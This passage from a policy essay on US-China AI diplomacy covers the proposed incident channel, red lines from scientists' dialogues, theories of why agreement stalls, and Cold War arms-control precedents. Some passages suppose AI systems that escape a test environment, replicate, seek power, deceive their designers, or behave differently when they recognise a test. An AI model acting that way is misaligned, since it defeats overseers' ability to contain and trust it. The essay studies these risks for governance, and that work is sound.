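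The evidence for the military agreement is weaker too. Both governments published the 2024 wording, but Bessent announced the 2026 agreement in a television interview. News Made Clear's summary of the Chinese account includes human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions.

### What exists so far

| Subject | Basis | Not yet public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue | Matching statements by both governments | Permanent staff, agenda |
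| Incident channel | Matching statements by both governments | Definition of an incident, contacts, deadline for a warning |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Which tests, who takes part |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's remarks to NBC | What they are and whom they bind |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | A text, and what counts as "major" |

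By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. They may have held one privately, or may count the Shenzhen meeting as that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An alert channel can fail because no one answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These cases support the view of Kelly and colleagues, stated in the title of their commentary, that the two capitals "need a habit of talking" before the first crisis. The Washington summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according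 to CBS News.

### What would count as a serious incident?

Public statements give two clues about the channel's scope. The original American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, a test based on an incident's consequences. EconoTimes reports that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, a test based on where the model came from. Many incidents would meet one test but not the other.

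Officials could draw on existing rules in their own countries. China's guidelines on generative AI emergencies grade incidents by severity. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI, but California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents". The three cases below are hypothetical, and the likely reactions are inferences from each government's documents.

**A model enters outside systems during a test.** Suppose an American developer is testing a model in an environment it believes is closed. The model gets out and enters a Chinese company's computers. The developer stops it the same day, and nobody is hurt.

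Beijing would probably consider the intrusion serious. TC260's 2026 framework lists unauthorised access by models as a risk, and Chinese investigators might at first mistake the intrusion for an American cyberattack. Washington might treat it as a private company's accident unless the affected computers belonged to a bank or a power grid. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt.

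Yet the channel would be most useful in this case. A quick message explaining that the intrusion was an accident and had stopped could prevent retaliation. Each government would want such a message if the other country's model had caused the accident, so each has a reason to promise one in return.

But the American government might not know in time. The developer would notice first, and federal law does not specifically require it to report such an event. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, points out that the plans do not involve the private sector. Unless companies are required to inform their own government quickly, Washington could learn of the incident from Beijing.

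**Criminals use AI in a cyberattack.** Suppose a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to shut down an American water utility. Washington would almost certainly count this, because it threatens critical infrastructure. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks.

Beijing might reply that the gang is responsible, not the model, and that neither the developer nor the Chinese government knew about the attack. That would be fair, because a developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. Chinese officials would have little reason to answer if Washington used the channel to assign blame, but more if it asked for help, for example in recognising the model's activity on a network. Xi's offer to guard jointly against malicious use suggests that Beijing is willing in principle to discuss the subject. Beijing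 also has an interest in such warnings, since its minister of state security has described American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

The channel would be much less useful if a government were behind the attack. Neither country would announce its own spying or sabotage, and investigators can take weeks to identify an attacker. The rule would work better if it required a warning based on the damage, before anyone knew who was responsible.

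Suppose thousands of AI-generated videos spread widely, falsely showing a dam collapsing near a Chinese city. Residents flee, and several people die in the traffic. Beijing would very probably call this a serious AI incident, since false information and social disorder are prominent concerns in its rules on generative AI.

Washington would probably resist including it. The Trump administration has treated work on misinformation as a threat to free speech, and Beijing could use a duty to report false content to demand the removal of political criticism. American officials would accept that the deaths were serious but might blame the event on fraud or panic instead of AI.

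Some false content would concern both governments. A convincing fake video of a president announcing a missile launch, for example, could affect a military decision within minutes. Negotiators could therefore have the channel cover fabricated military orders and leave out other false content. This would disappoint Chinese officials who want broader coverage, but neither side could easily use the category for censorship.

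The accident during a test requires the least political agreement of the three cases, and negotiators could describe it without using "safety", "security" or "super intelligence". They could agree to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in the other country. Officials would still have to decide how much damage warrants a call, but a low threshold would at least give them practice.

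### Red lines from unofficial talks

Scientists have gone further than governments in proposing thresholds. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings that bring together Chinese and Western researchers. They began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed a statement with five red lines:

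- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its power or influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
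- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

The scientists mostly described what an AI system does or can do, so they did not have to settle what AI is. Chinese and Western signatories also agreed on a single page about loss of control and misuse, which is some evidence that the vocabulary need not prevent agreement. But they were a self-selected group who already worried about these dangers, and they did not have to defend the text to a ministry, a party or a company's shareholders.

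Their red lines would only partly solve the problem of the alert channel. The model that enters a company's computers during a test might not cross any of them if it caused little financial loss. The gang that attacks the water utility would cross the line on cyberattacks only if the model could have done the work by itself. False videos are not on the list. Officials would also have to replace words in the thresholds such as "unduly" and "substantially" with something measurable.

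At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called for international arrangements to prepare for AI emergencies and for research into ways of verifying safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify. Verification is the hardest part, because a red line on what a model can do requires someone to test the model before release, and neither government has offered to let the other examine its most advanced models.

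Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS run their talks separately from these dialogues. Companies have also joined unofficial meetings. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva the previous year. Such meetings could help fill the channel's most obvious gap, because developers know what went wrong in their own tests and could advise officials on which incidents deserve a warning.

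## Do conceptions or interests block agreement?

American and Chinese officials have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. They have not agreed to limit anything that either government wanted to do. One explanation is that the two governments have different ideas of what AI is. Another is that they are rivals and would refuse limits even if they agreed on every definition. A third view is that governments describe AI to suit what they already want.

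### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Agreement should be likelier when | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptions block agreement | Governments have similar conceptions, or one moves closer to the other | Governments agree although their conceptions differ widely |
| Rivalry blocks agreement | Relations improve, chip controls loosen, or neither side expects to gain by waiting | Rivals agree while their disputes get worse |
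| Framings serve interests | Both sides benefit, whatever they have been saying about AI | A government keeps its framing after it becomes costly |

Guo and Zhang make the fullest case for conceptions. They object that the competing theories all assume that governments are regulating the same thing.

American policy since 2020 is better evidence for rivalry as the explanation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the framing of AI changed sharply between Biden and Trump, whose officials avoided the word "safety". Yet both presidents restricted China's access to advanced chips and held limited talks with Beijing. The first Trump administration began the semiconductor controls in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. If the American conception of AI determined policy towards China,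 that policy would probably have changed more.

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an example of the third view. It argues that the administration can present any slowdown as strategically dangerous by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security. Trump's statements give this some support. On 14 September 2026, while technology executives were asking for regulation, he wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two months later, after the midterm elections, he was discussing "minimum guardrails" with Xi. His description of AI changed so quickly that it probably doesn't drive the policy.

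The third view works less well for China, whose planners wanted to put digital technology into every industry years before chip shortages gave them a reason to play down the race. It also works badly for the EU, which chose product law in large part because of what its treaties allow.

### How a conception can change an interest

Conceptions and interests are hard to separate because what a government wants from AI depends partly on what it thinks AI is. We can see this in a simple game where two governments each decide whether to hold back on risky AI development or race. The numbers below are invented scores for one government, and higher is better.

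| Outcome | Score if AI is a useful tool | Score if the winner takes everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

A government that sees AI as a tool does best when both sides hold back, because it values avoiding an accident more than coming first. Holding back is worth 4 to it if the other side also holds back and 1 if the other side races. Racing is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases. If it puts the chance that the other side will hold back at *p*, the expected value of holding back is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. It should therefore hold back if *p* is above one half. Inspections, regular contact or anything else that raises *p* could change its decision.

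For a government that thinks the winner takes everything, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so more trust won't persuade that government to hold back. If the other government knows this, it will race too, even if it regards AI as a tool.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used two games of this kind, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in a 1978 article on cooperation between rivals. Real governments meet repeatedly and can punish broken promises, which makes restraint more attractive than it is in a single round. Even a government that believes the winner takes everything would score racing alone much lower, perhaps below mutual restraint, if it thought a hurried superintelligence might escape its control. Whether American officials take loss of control seriously may therefore matter more for an agreement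 than whether they call the technology "super".

### Three cases

In February 2025 China and the EU signed the Paris summit statement, despite their very different ideas of AI, and the United States did not. Supporters of the conceptions explanation can point out that a text about access and inequality suited Beijing's idea, but that doesn't explain the EU's signature. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing doesn't easily explain the American refusal, since France led the summit and the statement would have restrained China as little as the United States. China's interest is easier to see, because it gave up nothing by signing and looked cooperative. Governments can therefore sign a declaration without a common conception of AI, but this case doesn't show whether they could agree to something that required sacrifices.

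In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, days after Trump had renamed AI at the United Nations. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether conceptions block agreement, because the American framing had moved further from China's while the president stayed the same. But the renaming changed little except vocabulary, so the underlying conception may not have changed. The agreement also left "incident" undefined, and Guo and Zhang could fairly reply that two governments regulating different things under one name would produce such an agreement.

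A simple version of the rivalry explanation does no better with the 2026 agreement. Less than three weeks before it, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. But trade relations were improving. According to Ng, the summits in Beijing and Washington also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the trade truce to January 2027. Whether the explanation fits the agreement therefore depends on whether relations are measured by trade or by chip restrictions.

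Relative position has the same problem as an explanation. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A smaller gap could make Washington more willing to talk, because it can no longer count on staying well ahead, or less willing, because a small concession could be enough to lose the lead. Since relative position could explain either response, neither response is evidence for that explanation.

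In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, Biden's Commerce Department expanded its chip controls again. Rivals can therefore agree on a narrow danger during a technology dispute. But this promise was easy to make, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree to promises that either would find difficult.

The three cases are not enough to tell whether conceptions or interests block agreement, because too much else changed between them, including the president, the subject and the gap between the two countries' models. They are also a biased sample, since governments announce what they agree on and rarely publish the proposals they dropped. A more useful case would be a precise proposal that required both countries to give something up, such as a joint limit on training runs, but no such proposal is public.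 If Washington and Beijing both fully understood one and still rejected it, differing definitions could not explain the rejection.

Comparing allies doesn't help much to separate the two explanations either. The ten countries and the EU that backed the leaders' text at Seoul shared a concern about frontier models, but nearly all of them were also American allies, so the conceptions and rivalry explanations both predict their support.

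### Chips and copied models

Two disputes would continue even if the United States and China adopted the same definitions. One is over chips. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the H200, which requires a licence and is not the company's best. The restrictions of November 2026 also cover chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that few Chinese orders for the H200 had come in because China was trying to build its own chips. He also said that keeping a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

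Chip controls make sense to American officials under almost any conception of AI. The same processors can train a frontier model or run software in thousands of factories. Whichever use matters more, a government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to restrict them, and Beijing has an equally good reason to object.

The controls also hinder safety rules that depend on measuring computation. An agreement between the two governments might require developers to report every training run above a certain size, along with the hardware they used. A Chinese developer that had trained its model on Nvidia H100s, which Washington has barred from sale to China since 2022, would then have to either file a false report or provide evidence of an export violation. American negotiators could promise not to use the reports for enforcement, but Congress might not accept that, and Chinese companies might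 not believe it.

The dispute over copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. By September 2026 the American government was also making such accusations.

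Washington and Beijing could disagree about who may learn from whose model even if they shared the same idea of AI. The dispute also makes cooperation on testing harder, because an evaluator who sends a model a hundred thousand test questions looks, in the developer's records, much like someone trying to copy it. Developers protect themselves by limiting access and hiding their models' reasoning, which is one of the things a foreign safety tester would most like to see. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the full reasoning.

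### The security dilemma

When one country takes steps to make itself safer, its rival may feel threatened and respond, which can leave both worse off. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It can also affect AI safety proposals. A country that suggests slowing AI development may sincerely fear an accident, but it may also hope to protect its lead or gain time to catch up, and its rival cannot easily tell its motives.

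The reaction to an essay in September 2026 illustrates this. In the essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI companies should slow down and that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

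The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times (2026), in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Trump claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Chinese officials and the American president both objected to calls for restraint on the grounds that their rival would benefit.

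In a pure security dilemma, each side misreads the other's defensive measures, but Beijing's reading was partly correct. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". From an American point of view, the two halves of his proposal fit together, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down without losing first place, but to China the proposal was an invitation to slow down while in second place. Beijing was also not turning down an offer from the American government, since Amodei runs a company whose advice Trump had just rejected.

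In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both understood what an atomic bomb was, but their conflicting interests kept them from agreeing on how to control it. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. Washington would have given up its bombs only after the control system was working. Soviet diplomats saw this as a plan to preserve the American monopoly until then, and demanded that the United States disarm first.

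Talks can raise the same suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that the United States should keep talking to China because it learns from talks what the Chinese are doing and where they are succeeding or failing. Without talks, she said, Washington would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is good for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a reason to share less information at the next meeting.

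Governments can reduce the problem by starting with measures that help both sides about equally. China Daily reports two suggestions from a Brookings discussion in October. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that contain a model, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Neither would require a country to give up a lead, though a method for containing models safely would also make it easier to build more powerful ones.

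### Agreeing without a shared theory

In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" to describe how people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because animals have rights, another because the species could be a source of medicines, and a third because God created it. They can pass the same law, but they would probably pass nothing if they had to settle the philosophy first.

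Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it means in practice. Nearly everyone supports equality, but people differ over whether it permits racial preferences in university admissions. The summit declarations on AI are mostly agreements of this kind. Governments that sign a statement in favour of "safe" AI have agreed on the principle and left out the specifics, on which Sunstein thought agreement was often easier.

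Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in a 2021 paper, *Bridging the gap*, which was about divisions among researchers rather than governments. Some researchers worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could work together on selected policies without settling which danger mattered more. One of their examples was protecting the quality of public debate, which is useful now and would also help societies make decisions about more advanced AI later.

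The idea should carry over to governments in some cases. China might want a warning about a model that has broken into outside computers because it fears social disorder, while the United States might want the same warning because it fears for its power grid. But the two groups of researchers in Stix and Maas's paper mostly wanted each other to succeed, and neither risked losing a war if the other cheated. An agreement with no shared reasons can also break down when circumstances change, because the parties have no common basis for handling a case that nobody foresaw.

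### The American and Soviet record

Siddiqui and colleagues cite Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together even on matters at the centre of their competition. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have similar protection, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. Soviet engineers could use the idea without a treaty, and the United States did not have to reveal how its own locks worked.

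Several agreements followed:

- **The hotline (1963).** After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct teletype link between their capitals.
- **The accidents agreement (1971).** Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war.
- **The incidents at sea agreement (1972).** The two navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. Officers met every year to go through complaints.

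The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on where naval captains could point their guns without settling their disagreement about who was threatening whom. The closest precedent for the AI incident channel is the 1971 agreement between the two countries. Its negotiators defined the incidents it covered by an event and a possible consequence, and they included incidents that nobody could yet explain.

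The record also supports the rivalry explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had no serious disagreement about what a nuclear weapon was, yet they did not set up the hotline until almost 18 years after Hiroshima, and only after a crisis. They reached the agreements of 1971 and 1972 when relations were better and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Governments owned every warhead, whereas private companies own most frontier models. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but they can't show where a model's weights have been copied. An accidental nuclear explosion would be much easier to recognise than a model copying itself to another server.

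### When a shared definition is necessary

Critics can object that incompletely theorised agreements work only for simple promises. An alert system, a threshold and an inspection all require both sides to use terms the same way. An inspector, for example, cannot check compliance with a limit on something that each side defines differently. Guo and Zhang find that the EU organises its rules around the high-risk system, China around the model offered as a service and the United States around the automated system. A promise to report failures in "AI systems" could therefore reach three different groups of officials.

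Different conceptions of AI can make it harder to agree on definitions, but a treaty definition need not match anyone's conception. The 1972 naval agreement defined "ship" and "aircraft" for its own purposes, and American and Chinese lawyers could do the same with "covered model". They would still argue over its scope because each side would want it to include what it fears most. Different conceptions could therefore lengthen the negotiation without making agreement impossible.

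How exact the wording must be depends mainly on what happens when the parties disagree about a borderline case. Verified limits need more exact wording than warnings do, because an accusation of breaking a limit could end the agreement, while an unnecessary warning only leads to an extra phone call.

| Kind of agreement | Need for exact definitions | What negotiators would have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
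| Declaration of principles | Very low | Wording that nobody objects to |
| Technical exchange | Low | A topic, such as containing a model during tests |
| Rule on a particular act, such as a nuclear launch | Moderate | What counts as a human decision |
| Incident alert | Moderate to high | Which events count, and how serious they must be |
| Capability or compute threshold | High | Which models to test, how, and what score or amount counts |
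| Verified limit | Very high | All of this, plus what inspectors may see and what counts as a breach |

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer would use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without an outside safety test. A company uses 9 × 10²⁶ operations for the main training run and another 2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning afterwards. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, so the company needs the test unless "training" means only the main run. Its government would have a strong reason to prefer that narrower meaning.

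James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage, because the countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. More research could supply the missing data without changing either side's conception of AI, but only if companies and governments were willing to share what they found.

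The Soviet and American arms talks that began in 1969 show that a dispute over definitions can also be about military advantage. Soviet negotiators wanted "strategic" weapons to mean any that could strike the other country's territory, which would have included American aircraft based in Europe. The Americans preferred a definition based on range, which left most of those aircraft out. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons avoided the question by covering only missile launchers. The two sides also did not agree on what made a missile "heavy", and the Soviet Union later deployed a much larger missile than the Americans had expected the agreement to allow. Each government understood the other's definition and rejected it because of the weapons it would have counted.
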